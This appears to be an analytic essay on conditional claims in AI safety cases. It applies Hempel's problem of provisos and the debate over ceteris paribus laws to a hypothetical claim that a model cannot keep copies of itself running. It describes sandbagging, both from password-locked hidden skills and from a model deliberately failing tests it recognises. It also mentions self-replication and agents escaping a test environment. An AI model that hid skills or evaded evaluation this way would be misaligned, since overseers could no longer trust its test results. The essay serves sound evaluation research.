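# Untestable background conditions in safety cases for AI systems

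## Safety cases and the conditions their claims depend on

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Engineers write them for nuclear plants, railways, oil platforms and military aircraft, and since 2024 AI researchers have been trying to write them for large AI models. The claims in a safety case nearly always come with conditions. An engineer might argue that a bridge is safe as long as no lorry over 40 tonnes crosses it, and an AI developer that a model cannot carry out an attack as long as nobody gives it stolen passwords. A background condition is something that must be true for a claim to hold but that the claim's own evidence does not establish. The bridge's owner can check the weight of lorries with a weighbridge at each end, but some of the conditions behind claims about AI are much harder to check.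 People who have thought about this disagree on how much weight to give a claim that depends on a condition perhaps nobody can check.

### From reactors to language models

The UK nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965 in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, according to *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025). Regulators were to set goals and leave operators to show how their plants met them, because a detailed rulebook would always lag behind the engineering. Other industries followed after their own disasters: offshore oil and gas after the Piper Alpha explosion, the railways after the King's Cross fire and the Clapham derailment, and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017. The method has a mixed reputation. The review of the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod in Afghanistan in 2006 showed how a safety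 case can become a paperwork exercise, and Habli and colleagues concede that industries adopt the approach because it looks sensible, without conclusive evidence that it works.

In *Safety Cases* (March 2024), Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues proposed that AI developers use safety cases to justify decisions to train or deploy a model. They sorted the possible arguments into four categories, the first of which is total inability to cause a catastrophe. In October 2024, Buhl and colleagues published *Safety cases for frontier AI*, which sets the bar at "safe enough", meaning that the system does not pose unacceptable risk. The UK's AI Security Institute made safety cases a research agenda the same year, and its researchers later wrote sketches and templates. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases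 in their safety frameworks.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which asks for structured safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for what it does) continues. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". The Indian Express points out in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* that the guidelines do not cover deployment. By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced, along with a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and from there to the public. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) thought the September guidelines were good but doubted that carrying out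 all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. One of his worries is the practice of listing the remaining risks one by one, since such a list protects only against the risks its writers thought of.

Safety engineers also object that most AI safety cases begin when the model already exists and amount to a report that the developer looked for trouble and found none. Feakins and colleagues argue that an aircraft, by contrast, is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and that the absence of crashes in test flights is only one part of the case. The objection is fair, but AI developers work this way partly because nobody designs a language model's skills one at a time. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) write in *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems* that developers discover what a model can do after they have trained it. An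 inability claim, which says that a model cannot do some stated harmful thing, therefore depends very heavily on tests of the finished model, and on background conditions for whatever those tests leave open.

### One claim, taken apart

Consider a hypothetical inability claim:

> Model M cannot keep a copy of itself running on rented computers for 30 days, provided nobody outside helps it and its developer did not train it to hide the skill.

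OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists autonomous replication and sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test, as research categories. These are capabilities that could cause severe harm but do not yet meet the company's criteria for regular tracking.

Suppose the developer builds a realistic simulation of the market for rented computers. In each of 20 trials, the developer instructs M to get a copy of itself running there and keep it running, but no copy lasts beyond day nine.

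Lee and colleagues describe Claims–Arguments–Evidence, the usual way to break down such a case. A claim is a true-or-false statement about some object; their example is that a model cannot perform some harmful capability. Evidence is an artefact that establishes facts, here the logs of the 20 attempts. The argument is the rule that connects the logs to the claim. Going from "it failed 20 times" to "it can't do it" takes several steps, which people tend to skip because the conclusion seems immediate. It holds only if the imitation market resembles the real one in the ways that matter, 20 attempts are enough to catch a skill that works only now and then, and M was trying.

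Even careful authors can leave out the argument that connects evidence to a claim. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues published a template for a "cyber inability" case, which is meant to show that a model lacks dangerous hacking skills. The template claims that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattack, and Feakins and colleagues object that the evidence sits directly under this claim with no argument in between. The omission matters because an author writing that argument would have had to include "assuming the model was trying", and the template has no other place to state that assumption.

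### Where the notations put conditions

Safety engineers often draw their arguments as diagrams, and Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is one of the two popular notations. Its reference text is the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard (Version 3)* (2021), by the Assurance Case Working Group (ACWG) of Britain's Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC). A GSN diagram has six main kinds of element. The table describes them, following *Model Elements in GSN*, a manual from the diagram software maker Astah, and the right-hand column gives an example of each for M.

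| Element | What it holds | In the case for M |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A claim | M cannot keep a copy of itself running on rented computers for 30 days |
| Strategy | The inference from lower goals to a higher one | Argue from M's failures in realistic attempts |
| Solution | A pointer to an item of evidence | The logs of the 20 attempts |
| Context | Background information, or a pointer to it | "Running" means answering a request at least once an hour |
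| Justification | A reason for a choice | Thirty days takes in one full monthly bill |
| Assumption | A statement left unsupported on purpose | The developer did not train M to hide the skill |

Goals, strategies and solutions form the trunk of the diagram. Context, justifications and assumptions hang off the side.

Context and assumptions are easy to confuse, but the difference matters for conditional claims. In SCSC's published translation of GSN into a common exchange format for such diagrams, an assumption becomes an ordinary claim labelled "assumed". Like a goal, it can be false, but somebody has decided not to argue for it. A proposal on the issue tracker of the Object Management Group (OMG), which maintains the exchange format, defines context as a rule for what an expression means in a particular part of the argument. Such a rule can be unhelpful or odd, but it cannot be false in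 the way that "the developer did not train M to hide the skill" can.

The international standard for assurance cases, which may concern security or reliability as well as safety, is ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026, and it divides a case differently. In the 2011 edition, ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering*, an assurance case contains a top-level claim, systematic argumentation for it, and the evidence and "explicit assumptions" on which the argumentation rests. The 2022 edition that replaced it, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering*, treats an argument as a set of inferences that derive claims from premises, and places both scope and assumptions under context. The UK Ministry of Defence's guidance in *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* counts assumptions as part of the argument, alongside strategies and justifications, because they all help to link the evidence to the goal.

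The two conditions that follow "provided" in the claim about M have different functions. "Nobody outside helps it" limits what the claim covers. If a stranger pays the rent and a copy of M runs for a year, that doesn't refute the claim, which is only about M on its own. "Its developer did not train it to hide the skill" is needed for the step from the logs to the claim. If the developer did train M to hide the skill, then M has the skill, and the 20 failures are not evidence that it lacks it. The help condition belongs with scope, and the hiding condition is an assumption under the strategy, though an author who follows the 2022 edition of the standard can put both in the same box.

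The wording of the example makes matters worse because it moves the hiding condition from the argument into the claim. A developer who had trained M to hide the skill could then sign the sentence without saying anything false, because the condition would fail and the claim would not apply.

In *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, Long (2026), a doctoral student in safety assurance at the University of York, explains that engineers start by drawing a boundary around the system, with the things the designer controls inside and the environment outside. They then argue for safety only under stated environmental conditions, called the operational design domain, and usually only for intended use. Most external support for M, meaning help from people, other models, tools, money, accounts or network access, lies outside the boundary. Developer intent, meaning what the developer meant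 the system to do, including any undisclosed aim built in by training, lies inside it. In most engineering, everyone can take the inside for granted because the designer wants the safety case to be true and knows what went into the machine. With M, however, a reader outside the company may have more reason to doubt what is inside the boundary than what is outside it.

Developers' published capability thresholds also depend on such conditions, often implicitly. Habli and colleagues discuss a Google DeepMind threshold for a model that could significantly help a non-expert develop a known biological threat. They note that harm would follow only if there were a non-expert who wanted to do this and could get the materials. The threshold is therefore partly a claim about the society around the model.

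### Unstated, untested, untestable

All claims rest on assumptions. Critics often raise this as an objection to conditional safety claims, but it is more helpful to ask what exactly is wrong with a given assumption.

A condition that a claim depends on may be unstated. The claim about M excludes the case in which the developer trained M to hide the skill, but it does not mention the case in which M, without such training, works out that it is being tested and decides to fail. Both are sandbagging, and either would invalidate the inference from the logs. Once someone notices the omission, adding a sentence to the claim fixes it.

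A condition can also be untested simply because nobody has checked it, even though people have the means to do so. Suppose the testers recorded all network traffic during the 20 attempts, and the recordings would show whether anyone outside had secretly sent M money, but no one has opened the files. Checking this condition would take only effort. Testers might once have listed isolation from the internet as a condition without testing it. In July 2026, however, OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and attacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face. OpenAI now has teams of its strongest models try to reach the live internet from inside its research systems to find out whether the isolation holds.

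An untestable condition is a worse problem. A condition is untestable when every available observation is equally likely whether it holds or fails. In symbols, with C for the condition and E for any observation that someone could actually make:

P(E | C) = P(E | not C), for every available E.

By Bayes's rule, an observation multiplies the odds on C by the ratio of its probability if C is true to its probability if C is false. If that ratio is 1 for every possible observation, no amount of testing changes the odds. Suppose the developer could teach M to keep itself running and lock the skill behind a long password, so that without the password M behaves exactly as it would have without the training. An outside evaluator who can only send M instructions and read the replies would then see the same things whether or not M had the skill, barring an extremely unlikely guess at the password. Whether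 real training can leave the rest of M's behavior exactly unchanged is an empirical question, and it may not be able to.

Whether a condition meets the definition depends on what is "available" to the person checking it. An employee with access to the training records could settle the password question in an afternoon, so for her the condition is only untested. The same condition can be untestable for a regulator and untested for the company that the regulator oversees. It can become testable for the regulator when the company opens its records or someone invents a better instrument. Stating a condition does not make it testable, so a report can list its assumptions candidly and still leave readers unable to check any of them.

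### Three complaints that go by the name "empty"

A harsher charge is that a conditional claim has no content at all. Three different complaints hide in it.

Suppose the claim is "M cannot keep a copy of itself running for 30 days, provided nothing enables it to". If a copy runs for 31 days, the developer can say that something must have enabled it to, and the claim stands. The claim is empty because its condition excludes every counterexample by definition, so no possible observation could count against it. Nobody would write the condition so openly, but a developer who never defined "outside help" beforehand, and who finds some new form of it each time M succeeds, makes the claim just as empty.

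The original wording also allows "helps" to be read so broadly that selling M an hour of computer time counts as help. The condition then never holds for a copy on rented computers, because someone is always renting them out. In elementary logic, an "if" sentence with a false condition is automatically true, so the claim about M is true, and so is its opposite ("M can keep a copy running, provided nobody helps it"). People can avoid this result by reading the claim as being about what would happen if the condition held, and engineers do reason usefully about frictionless bearings that no factory will ever make. Even so, the claim is no use to a regulator who has to decide about M in a world where computer time is for sale.

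The remaining complaint is that no available evidence bears on a claim, even though the claim is meaningful. Suppose the developer deleted M, including every copy and record of it, before anyone ran the test. The original claim was true or false of M, and a test before the deletion might well have refuted it, but now no one will ever find out. Rewording the claim would not fix this lack of evidence. The claim about "nothing enables it to" does need rewording, because its problem is one that no test could solve.

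Even if M still exists and the claim keeps its original form, a test result can have more than one explanation. If M fails 20 times, it may lack the skill, or its developer may have trained it to fail. If M succeeds and a copy is still answering requests on day 31, the claim may be false, or someone outside may have paid a bill. Each result bears on the claim and its conditions together, so a person determined to save or reject the claim can usually find a condition to blame. Philosophers of science ran into this problem with laws of nature, and Carl Hempel called the assumptions that cause it provisos. Safety engineers met it in practice and keep lists of defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a step in a safety case. The two groups disagree about what a pass or a failure shows about the claim.

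## Hempel's problem of provisos

*Provisoes* (Hempel, 1988) argued that a prediction normally doesn't follow logically from a theory and the facts of the case. It also depends on an assumption that the theory does not contain and that people seldom write down. Hempel was criticizing a view of science that he had done much to promote, in which the theory and the facts are enough to deduce the prediction.

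### The broken magnet

Hempel works with an elementary theory of magnetism. It contains some laws, for instance that every part of a magnet is itself a magnet, and some practical criteria that connect the word "magnet" with things anyone can see. Suppose a student notices iron filings clinging to a metal bar. She reasons as follows:

1. The bar is a magnet.
2. If she breaks it in two, both pieces will be magnets, and their poles will attract or repel each other.
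3. If she hangs the pieces by long thin threads, close together and at the same height, they will swing into a straight line.

The theory does not guarantee any of this. The bar could be lead with glue on it, or a magnet under the board could be holding the filings in place. If she breaks the bar while it is very hot, the pieces may lose their magnetism. A strong magnetic field of suitable direction in the room would turn the hanging pieces parallel to each other, so they would not form a line. A strong draught would also make the prediction fail.

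Suppose a student infers that a metal bar is a magnet because iron filings cling to it. She then breaks the bar in two and predicts that the pieces, hung close together on threads, will settle into a straight line. Philosophers had long discussed the first inference, which goes from evidence to a hypothesis that would explain it, and few people expect such reasoning to be conclusive. The gap in the second is more surprising, because the student is reasoning from the theory to what she will see, and logic ought to be enough for that. Yet even if the laws of magnetism are true and both pieces are magnets, they may not line up, because a draught from an open window could turn them. Her prediction also depends on the assumption that the pieces turn only under the magnetic forces they exert on each other. Hempel calls this kind of assumption a proviso, and the laws of magnetism don't imply it.

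### The missing premise

He writes the inference like this:

(P · S1 · T) → S2

The dots mean "and". T is the theory, S1 the stated facts about the case, S2 the prediction, and P the proviso that no factor beyond those in S1 affects the outcome. For the student, S1 describes two magnets hanging close together, and S2 is the prediction that they will form a straight line. P excludes draughts, stray fields and everything else that could turn the magnets.

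A proviso belongs to one particular application of a theory. Adding a general clause to the theory of magnetism saying that nothing ever disturbs magnets would only make the theory false. The student needs to assume only that nothing disturbs these two pieces this afternoon. That assumption may be true in one room and false in the next, even though the theory is the same.

Whether a proviso holds depends on what is actually present, whatever anyone knows about it. Probabilistic reasoning has a well-known rule that one should use all the evidence one has. A student who takes account of everything she knows has obeyed that rule, but her proviso is still false if there is an electromagnet in the next room that she has never heard of. Hempel calls the first requirement epistemic completeness and the second ontic completeness. S1 can be true in every detail and still leave something out. (If she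 has misread an instrument, or somebody has lied to her about the bar, then S1 itself is false, which is a separate fault.)

Such an assumption can be hard to put into words. For two stars that orbit each other, P has to exclude electric, magnetic and frictional forces, radiation pressure and, Hempel adds, any "telekinetic, angelic, or diabolic influences". Celestial mechanics has no vocabulary for most of these. But the force in Newton's second law is the total force on a body, so an astronomer can state the proviso by writing that the total force on each star equals the gravitational pull of the other. This excludes every other force, including those the theory cannot name. To apply the proviso, however, she must still assume that she left nothing out when she worked out the total.

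Probabilities don't remove the problem either. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap suggested in 1956 that theoretical terms have only probable links to observation. An occasional draught would then be one of the exceptions such a link allows for. Hempel replies that theories do not contain the probabilities this would require. The theory of magnetism, for example, includes no figure for how often draughts or stray fields interfere with hanging magnets. He doubts that any science has such figures that can be used without further provisos, and he expects the same problem in psychology, where theories link mental states to behaviour.

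AI evaluation is closer to psychology than to the physics of magnetism. In the hypothetical case of model M, all 20 attempts to keep a copy running ended by day nine. T is the assumption that a model with the skill to keep a copy running for 30 days will succeed in at least a quarter of its attempts when instructed to try. S1 is the supposition that M has this skill and received the instruction 20 times in a realistic imitation of the market. S2 is the prediction that at least one copy lasts 30 days. Given T and S1, if the attempts are independent, the chance that all 20 fail is at most 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%, so S2 is nearly certain. No copy lasted 30 days, and the evaluator would like to reject S1 and conclude that M lacks the skill. She can do so only if P holds, meaning that nothing apart from the skill and the instruction affected the results.

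P is false if M was sandbagging, whether by training or by its own choice, or if a fault in the simulated billing system closed every account on the ninth day. The calculation behind the 0.3% figure excludes these possibilities by assuming that a skilled M fails only through bad luck. Running 200 attempts would make the figure far smaller without changing how doubtful P is. The evaluator also has no single quantity, like Newton's total force, that would let her describe every other influence in one sentence.

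### Bundles of hypotheses

Hempel's problem may look familiar to readers who know the Duhem–Quine argument. The physicist Pierre Duhem and later the philosopher W. V. Quine pointed out that a single hypothesis predicts nothing by itself. To predict where a planet will appear on a photographic plate, an astronomer needs not only a theory of planetary motion but also optics, facts about the atmosphere and other things. If the planet appears in the wrong place, she can infer only that something she relied on is false.

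Hempel goes further than the Duhem–Quine argument, which allows that a large enough set of hypotheses entails the observation. He denies that even a complete system of theoretical principles would entail it. Suppose the student adds electromagnetism, aerodynamics and the rest of physics to her theory of magnetism. She can now calculate what a draught would do to a hanging magnet, but not whether there is a draught. These theories also don't imply that the forces they describe are the only ones that can move a body.

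Lange (1993) points out in *Natural Laws and the Problem of Provisos* that whether Hempel's problem goes further than Duhem and Quine's depends on what counts as a legitimate premise. If the student may add "there are no other relevant factors" to her bundle, the proviso becomes one more premise and the bundle entails the straight line after all. Lange concludes that Hempel must have thought such a premise inadmissible. That is hard to reconcile with the schema, which includes P among the premises, although Hempel warns that he has left its wording vague. The logical advance on Duhem and Quine therefore looks modest. The practical difference is larger, because an ordinary auxiliary assumption, such as that a thermometer reads correctly, can usually be checked, while no single check would establish that there are no other relevant factors.

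Hempel also points out that people can seldom state a proviso in purely observational language. This is a problem for some philosophers, who regard theories as devices for calculating further observations from earlier ones, so that using a theory of magnetism doesn't require believing in magnetic fields. The instructions for such a device would still have to mention magnetic fields, because they would have to restrict its use to places with no other fields. An evaluator has a similar problem with M, since "M was trying" does not describe anything in the logs.

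### Neptune and the oil drops

Blaming a failed prediction on the proviso can be reasonable. Before 1846, astronomers could not make the orbit of Uranus fit Newton's theory using only the pull of the sun and the known planets. Because the theory had strong support from other cases, some astronomers conjectured that an unknown planet was also pulling on Uranus, and the discovery of Neptune proved them right. On Hempel's account, a conjecture like this can be justified if it can be expressed in the theory's own terms and if adding the new factor to S1 yields correct predictions.

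The physicists Robert Millikan and Felix Ehrenhaft had a messier dispute. Millikan measured how fast tiny charged oil drops rose and sank between two charged metal plates. From the speeds he calculated the charge on each drop, and every charge was a whole-number multiple of a minimum charge, *e*. He took this as evidence that electricity comes in indivisible units. Ehrenhaft ran similar experiments and found charges that were not multiples of *e* and were often considerably smaller than *e*, which suggested that there were "sub-electrons". Millikan answered with a list of possible disturbances. Dust might have settled on the drops, evaporation might have made them lighter, or a weakening battery might have reduced the electric field. Ehrenhaft took great care to exclude such disturbances and still found charges that did not fit Millikan's pattern.

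Nobody ever fully established what caused Ehrenhaft's results. They were not generally reproducible, while Millikan's ideas held up in quite different applications, so researchers gradually stopped paying attention to Ehrenhaft, and Millikan won the Nobel Prize. Hempel, citing the historian Gerald Holton, adds that Millikan's own laboratory diaries contained several sets of deviant measurements that he did not publish. Millikan attributed them to disturbances, sometimes without even guessing at the source.

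The physicists were right about *e*, but much of their case for a disturbance in Ehrenhaft's laboratory was indirect and rested on the theory's success elsewhere. An inability claim about a new model has no such record of success. If its author attributes a result that conflicts with the claim to a disturbance that nobody can find, readers have much less reason to accept that explanation.

If scientists blamed every failure on an unspecified proviso, their theories would no longer predict or explain anything. Karl Popper called this sort of rescue a "conventionalist stratagem", and Hempel agrees that it cannot be a general policy. He thinks scientists in ordinary periods consider only the disturbances that some accepted theory recognises. When a Newtonian prediction fails, they look for friction or stray magnetic fields. They do not look for telekinesis, because no accepted theory covers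 when or how it acts, so they cannot check for it. Hüttemann (2014) similarly argues in *Ceteris Paribus Laws in Physics* that physicists need not list every disturbing factor in a law, because physics has methods for dealing with them.

This restraint is only as reliable as the accepted theories. In Hempel's account, Wilhelm Röntgen found that a photographic plate had turned black in a closed desk drawer, and physicists eventually recognised a new kind of radiation. Sometimes the theory itself has to be abandoned. Chemists once explained burning by the release of a substance called phlogiston. They could have added a proviso that nothing else was affecting its flow, but it would not have been a proper proviso, because phlogiston does not exist.

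### The planet that never turned up

Lakatos, in *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1970), had already imagined a Neptune story in which nobody finds the planet. A physicist working before Einstein uses Newton's theory to calculate the path of a small new planet, and the planet strays from it. He proposes that a second planet, too small for any existing telescope, is pulling it off course. Three years later astronomers have a bigger telescope and see nothing. He suggests that a cloud of cosmic dust is hiding the second planet, but a satellite finds no cloud. He then suggests that a magnetic field disturbed the satellite's instruments, but another satellite finds no field. Either he thinks of yet another explanation or everyone forgets the matter, and at no stage does anyone count the planet's deviation against Newton's theory.

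Lakatos attacked the view that a theory is scientific only if observations can disprove it. A theory like Newton's rules out an event only if no other factor influences that event. Such a factor might be far away in the universe, so nobody can observe that there is none. He says scientists normally read a ceteris paribus clause (Latin for "other things being equal") into a theory of this kind. An observation can then refute at most the theory and the clause together, and scientists can always keep the theory by replacing the clause.

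In the essay, which first appeared in Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge*, Lakatos argues that such clauses are the rule in science. If "all swans are white" means that being a swan causes whiteness, a black swan may show only that some other cause was also at work. By this reasoning, he remarks, irrefutability would become a hallmark of science. Hempel finds the phrase "ceteris paribus" unhelpful ("What other things, and equal to what?") and instead attaches his assumption to each individual application of a theory. The physicist in the story is not simply being evasive, because with each excuse he names a particular thing that somebody can look for. His fault is that he never counts the failed excuses together as evidence against the theory.

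### False or empty

A metre-long steel bar grows by about 1.2 millimetres when its temperature rises by 100 °C. This follows from the law ΔL = k · L₀ · ΔT, where ΔL is the change in length, k is a constant for the metal, L₀ is the original length and ΔT is the change in temperature. Lange points out that, read strictly, the law is false, because the bar will not grow by that amount if someone is hammering it inward at one end. One could add "unless someone is hammering on it", but a rigid casing would also stop the bar from growing. The list of exceptions has no obvious end, and some exceptions have exceptions of their own. For example, gentle taps on a bar that rests on a frictionless surface only push it along and don't affect how much it grows.

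The obvious remedy is to add "in the absence of other relevant factors". But unless someone can say which factors are relevant, the law is then compatible with the bar growing by any amount. Many claims that scientists accept as laws are therefore false without the clause and at risk of being empty with it. Lange rejects the response that such claims were never laws, because scientists use them as laws, both to explain things and to work out what would have happened in other circumstances. To resolve the problem, he argues that people who share a scientific practice already know what counts as a disturbance.

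Lange credits the dilemma to Hempel but admits that Hempel never states it. Earman and Roberts (1999), in *Ceteris Paribus, There Is No Problem of Provisos*, object that Hempel's provisos are conditions for applying a theory, not parts of its laws. Eliot (2011), in *Hempel's Provisos and Ceteris Paribus Clauses*, disagrees and treats the two difficulties as one cluster of problems, though he thinks Hempel's wording also introduces a more general scepticism.

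Distinguishing the two difficulties is useful for safety cases because an inability claim can face both. Inferring "M lacks the skill" from 20 failures requires a proviso about those 20 attempts, as in Hempel's schema. The claim also covers attempts that nobody has made yet, so its qualification about outside help must make it true without making it empty, which is Lange's dilemma.

### Absent or merely equal

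Some of these qualifications are much less troublesome than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* (2011) distinguishes definite conditions from open-ended ones. A condition is definite if someone can list or describe the excluded factors in advance. "Nobody is hammering on the bar" is definite. So is the astronomer's condition on the two stars, because the total force covers every case without a list. An open-ended condition excludes all interfering factors without a complete list of them. "Birds can fly, if nothing interferes" is open-ended, because after broken wings and oily feathers there will always be another exception to add. Lange's dilemma is a problem for open-ended conditions rather than definite ones, because people know what a definite condition excludes even if it turns out to be false.

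The other distinction is between exclusive conditions, which require interfering factors to be absent, and comparative ones, which require only that other factors be equal in the two situations compared. The claim that planets have elliptical orbits has the exclusive condition that no sizeable force besides the sun's pull, not even a constant one, acts on them. The claim that more alcohol in a driver's blood makes an accident more likely has a comparative condition. The driver's eyesight need not be perfect, but it has to be the same in both cases. Many claims need both. Heating a gas makes it expand if other factors stay equal, but the exact proportion holds only for gases that are close to ideal.

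Comparative conditions are easier to handle because an experimenter can meet them without knowing what all the other factors are. She splits her subjects into two groups at random, which balances the other factors between them apart from random error, and then changes one thing for one group. The method can still mislead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a trial in which a new teaching method beats the old one only because its novelty has made the teachers more motivated.

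Randomisation does not address the suspicion that M's developer trained it to hide a skill. The condition that no such training took place is definite, since it names the factor it excludes, but it is also exclusive. Secret training would affect all 20 attempts equally, and any two groups of attempts on M equally as well.

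## The view that open-ended conditions make a claim untestable

The claim about Lange's heated metal bar seemed to need an endless list of conditions, such as that nobody is hammering on the bar and that no rigid casing surrounds it. Earman, Roberts and Smith (2002), in *Ceteris Paribus Lost*, reply that the list is endless only for someone who avoids the vocabulary of physics. A physicist can replace the list with the single condition that there are no external boundary stresses on the bar, meaning that nothing outside pushes or pulls on its surface. Hammering and a rigid casing both violate this condition, as would anything else that squeezes the bar, including something nobody has thought of.

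The replacement may be slightly incomplete. Steel shrinks when its crystal structure changes at a little over 700 °C, even if nothing is pressing on it, so the law also needs a temperature range, which a metallurgist can specify.

These philosophers argue that adding a condition nobody could ever spell out makes a claim untestable, even if nothing was wrong with the claim before. This view is severe because many generalizations in psychology, biology and economics seem to need such conditions. It also counts against any inability claim that holds only "under normal circumstances" if its author can't say what normal circumstances are.

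### Lazy conditions

Earman and Roberts call a ceteris paribus clause lazy if its author could replace it with a precise condition but hasn't bothered to. Suppose the testers of model M report that it failed "under normal conditions". If they mean that it had $500 and the standard instructions, the phrase is lazy, because they could state those conditions instead. If they mean that nothing happened that could have spoiled the attempts, they probably can't replace the phrase with a precise condition.

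Sometimes people can't replace an open-ended clause with explicit conditions because they don't yet know when the generalization holds. Earman and colleagues regard this as a gap in the science that further research may close. A clause is philosophically interesting only if even someone with the best possible knowledge couldn't write out the conditions, because there are indefinitely many. *Thinking about Non-Universal Laws* (Reutlinger and Unterhuber 2014) explains that exceptions can't be listed if they are infinitely many and too varied for a finite description. The hammers and casings that can act on a metal bar are varied too, but they all put stress on its surface, so the single term "stress" from mechanics covers them.

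Earman and colleagues think the well-known examples from physics are all lazy in this way, or else confuse a law with one of its applications. For example, an astronomer can ignore friction when she predicts a planet's orbit without adding an exception to Newton's laws. Her prediction will be accurate enough if the forces she ignored are small, and she can use Newton's theory to work out how small they must be. She could not do so if the laws held only when no such forces were present. Similarly, the rule that falling bodies accelerate at a constant rate assumes no wind resistance. That is an assumption about a particular fall, since the laws of nature allow wind.

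This distinction does little to defend an inability claim. The astronomer can calculate how much friction is too much, but no theory of language models lets an evaluator calculate how much outside money, or how much suspicion of being tested, is too little to matter. She has to find out by experiment or make an assumption.

### The argument from testing

The weaker of Earman and colleagues' two objections to open-ended clauses is about meaning. "Other things being equal, all Fs are Gs" is false exactly when some F is not a G and nothing interfered. Someone who can say what counts as interference could have written that down instead of using an open-ended clause, while someone who can't say it also can't say when the statement is true or false. Earman and colleagues don't regard this objection as fatal, because people often use expressions meaningfully without being able to define them.

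They regard the objection about testing as decisive. It goes as follows:

1. A hypothesis is testable only if it leads to some prediction. The prediction may be a probability, and it may depend on auxiliary hypotheses.
2. Suppose that, other things being equal, all Fs are Gs, and that x is an F. It doesn't follow that x is a G, because something may have interfered.
3. It doesn't follow that x is a G with some particular probability either, because nothing in the statement lets anyone estimate how often things interfere.
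4. Further auxiliary hypotheses don't help unless one of them is that nothing interfered. (They might imply that x is a G all by themselves, but then checking x is not a test of the hypothesis.)
5. If people can check that nothing interfered, they can put what they check in place of the clause. They then have a strict claim, and the open-ended one has dropped out.
6. If people can't check it, the prediction relies on an auxiliary hypothesis that is itself untestable, and an honest test can't rely on one of those.

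A numerical example illustrates the third step. Suppose the claim is that a pill relieves headaches if nothing interferes, and let q be the probability that nothing interferes with a given dose. Then at least a fraction q of doses should work. If q is 0.9, relief in only 5 cases out of 100 is strong evidence against the claim. But the claim does not specify q. If q could be anything from 0 to 1, the claim is compatible with 5 successes as well as with 95. Applying Bayes's rule requires the probability of the result given the claim, and here that probability has no definite value.

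The argument seems weakest at the choice between steps 5 and 6, because checking comes in degrees. Testers can rarely prove that nothing interfered, but they can look for the most likely kinds of interference, and each search that finds nothing makes interference less probable. If they can defend even a rough lower limit on q, the claim leads to a prediction. Earman and colleagues could answer that the testers are now testing a claim with several named conditions and an estimate for the rest, instead of the open-ended one. That seems right, but it makes their conclusion less drastic, because an open-ended condition then ruins a test only to the extent that nobody can put any limit on how often the condition fails.

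### Correlations and excuses

Other philosophers reply that scientists confirm hedged generalizations all the time. Scientists might do this by showing that F and G usually go together in some large and interesting population. Earman and colleagues accept that this is evidence for the precise claim that F and G are correlated in that population, but they don't see why it should also support a vague claim from which nothing precise follows.

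Another suggestion is that the generalization earns support when scientists can explain each exception on independent grounds. But many white substances are safe to eat, and for each one that isn't, a chemist can presumably give a well-supported explanation of why it is dangerous. Nobody would conclude that white substances are safe to eat, other things being equal. (Earman and Roberts have a similar example about spherical bodies and electricity.)

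A correlation and good explanations of the exceptions may be enough together, but Earman and colleagues then ask what the hedged law adds to them. Even reasoning about what would have happened in other circumstances does not require it. To support the claim that the water in a cup would be salty if it had come from the Atlantic, one can point out that nearly all Atlantic water is salty, that nearly all the exceptions are water someone has purified, and that nobody has purified the water in the cup. One need not add a law that Atlantic water is salty, other things being equal.

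### Deciding afterwards what interfered

Lange answered his own dilemma by saying that people who share a scientific practice already know what counts as a disturbance, even if they could never write it all down. Earman and Roberts worry that this doesn't guarantee an honest test. Astrologers can say that a person's time of birth determines their character, other things being equal. When someone's character doesn't match the prediction, the astrologers can say that only a trained astrologer knows when the rule applies.

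Lange thinks scientists differ from astrologers because scientists have a genuine shared understanding and agree on what would test a hypothesis. Earman and Roberts reply that a whole community could quietly change what it counts as interference as the data come in, and its members might still agree about every case afterwards. They mention that some critics accuse psychoanalysts of doing this. They see no way to rule out the danger except to say before the test what the claim amounts to, without vague escape clauses.

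They don't show that scientists often do this, and the remark about psychoanalysis only reports what its critics think. They also became less hostile to Lange's view, saying in a note to the 2002 paper that his account of laws as rules of inference might be exactly right for hedged laws, though not for the laws of fundamental physics.

The worry about honesty seems more serious for an inability claim than for a law of physics, because a single company may decide what counts as interference. Suppose a copy of M is still running on day 31 and kept its files on a server that a university leaves open to everyone. If nobody defined "outside help" beforehand, the people who decide whether this was help may also be the ones who want to release M. They might decide fairly, but a reader outside the company has no way to tell.

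### Wants and brain states

The philosopher Stephen Schiffer has a different reason for doubting that anyone can complete such claims. His example is "If a person wants something, she'll take steps to get it". This is false as it stands, because she may want something else more. A psychologist could add that exception to the claim, since it is also about wants. But according to Earman and Roberts, Schiffer's point is that many other exceptions probably involve physical states of the body that would stop her from acting but don't correspond to any recognizable want or belief. Psychology has no words for these states, so no list of conditions in psychological terms would be complete.

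Adding facts about the brain may not be enough to complete the claim. Many different brain states could amount to wanting a drink, and Schiffer argued that for some of them there is probably no further condition that, together with the brain state, would guarantee that the person goes and gets one. Fischer Servi's *On the Schiffer-Fodor Controversy over Ceteris Paribus Psychological Laws* describes Schiffer's conclusion, published in *Mind* in 1991, as a denial that psychological statements fit the usual picture of correspondence to facts. If so, there may be no definite fact that makes the statement about wants true. The philosopher Jerry Fodor replied in the same issue that one can give adequate truth conditions for such statements.

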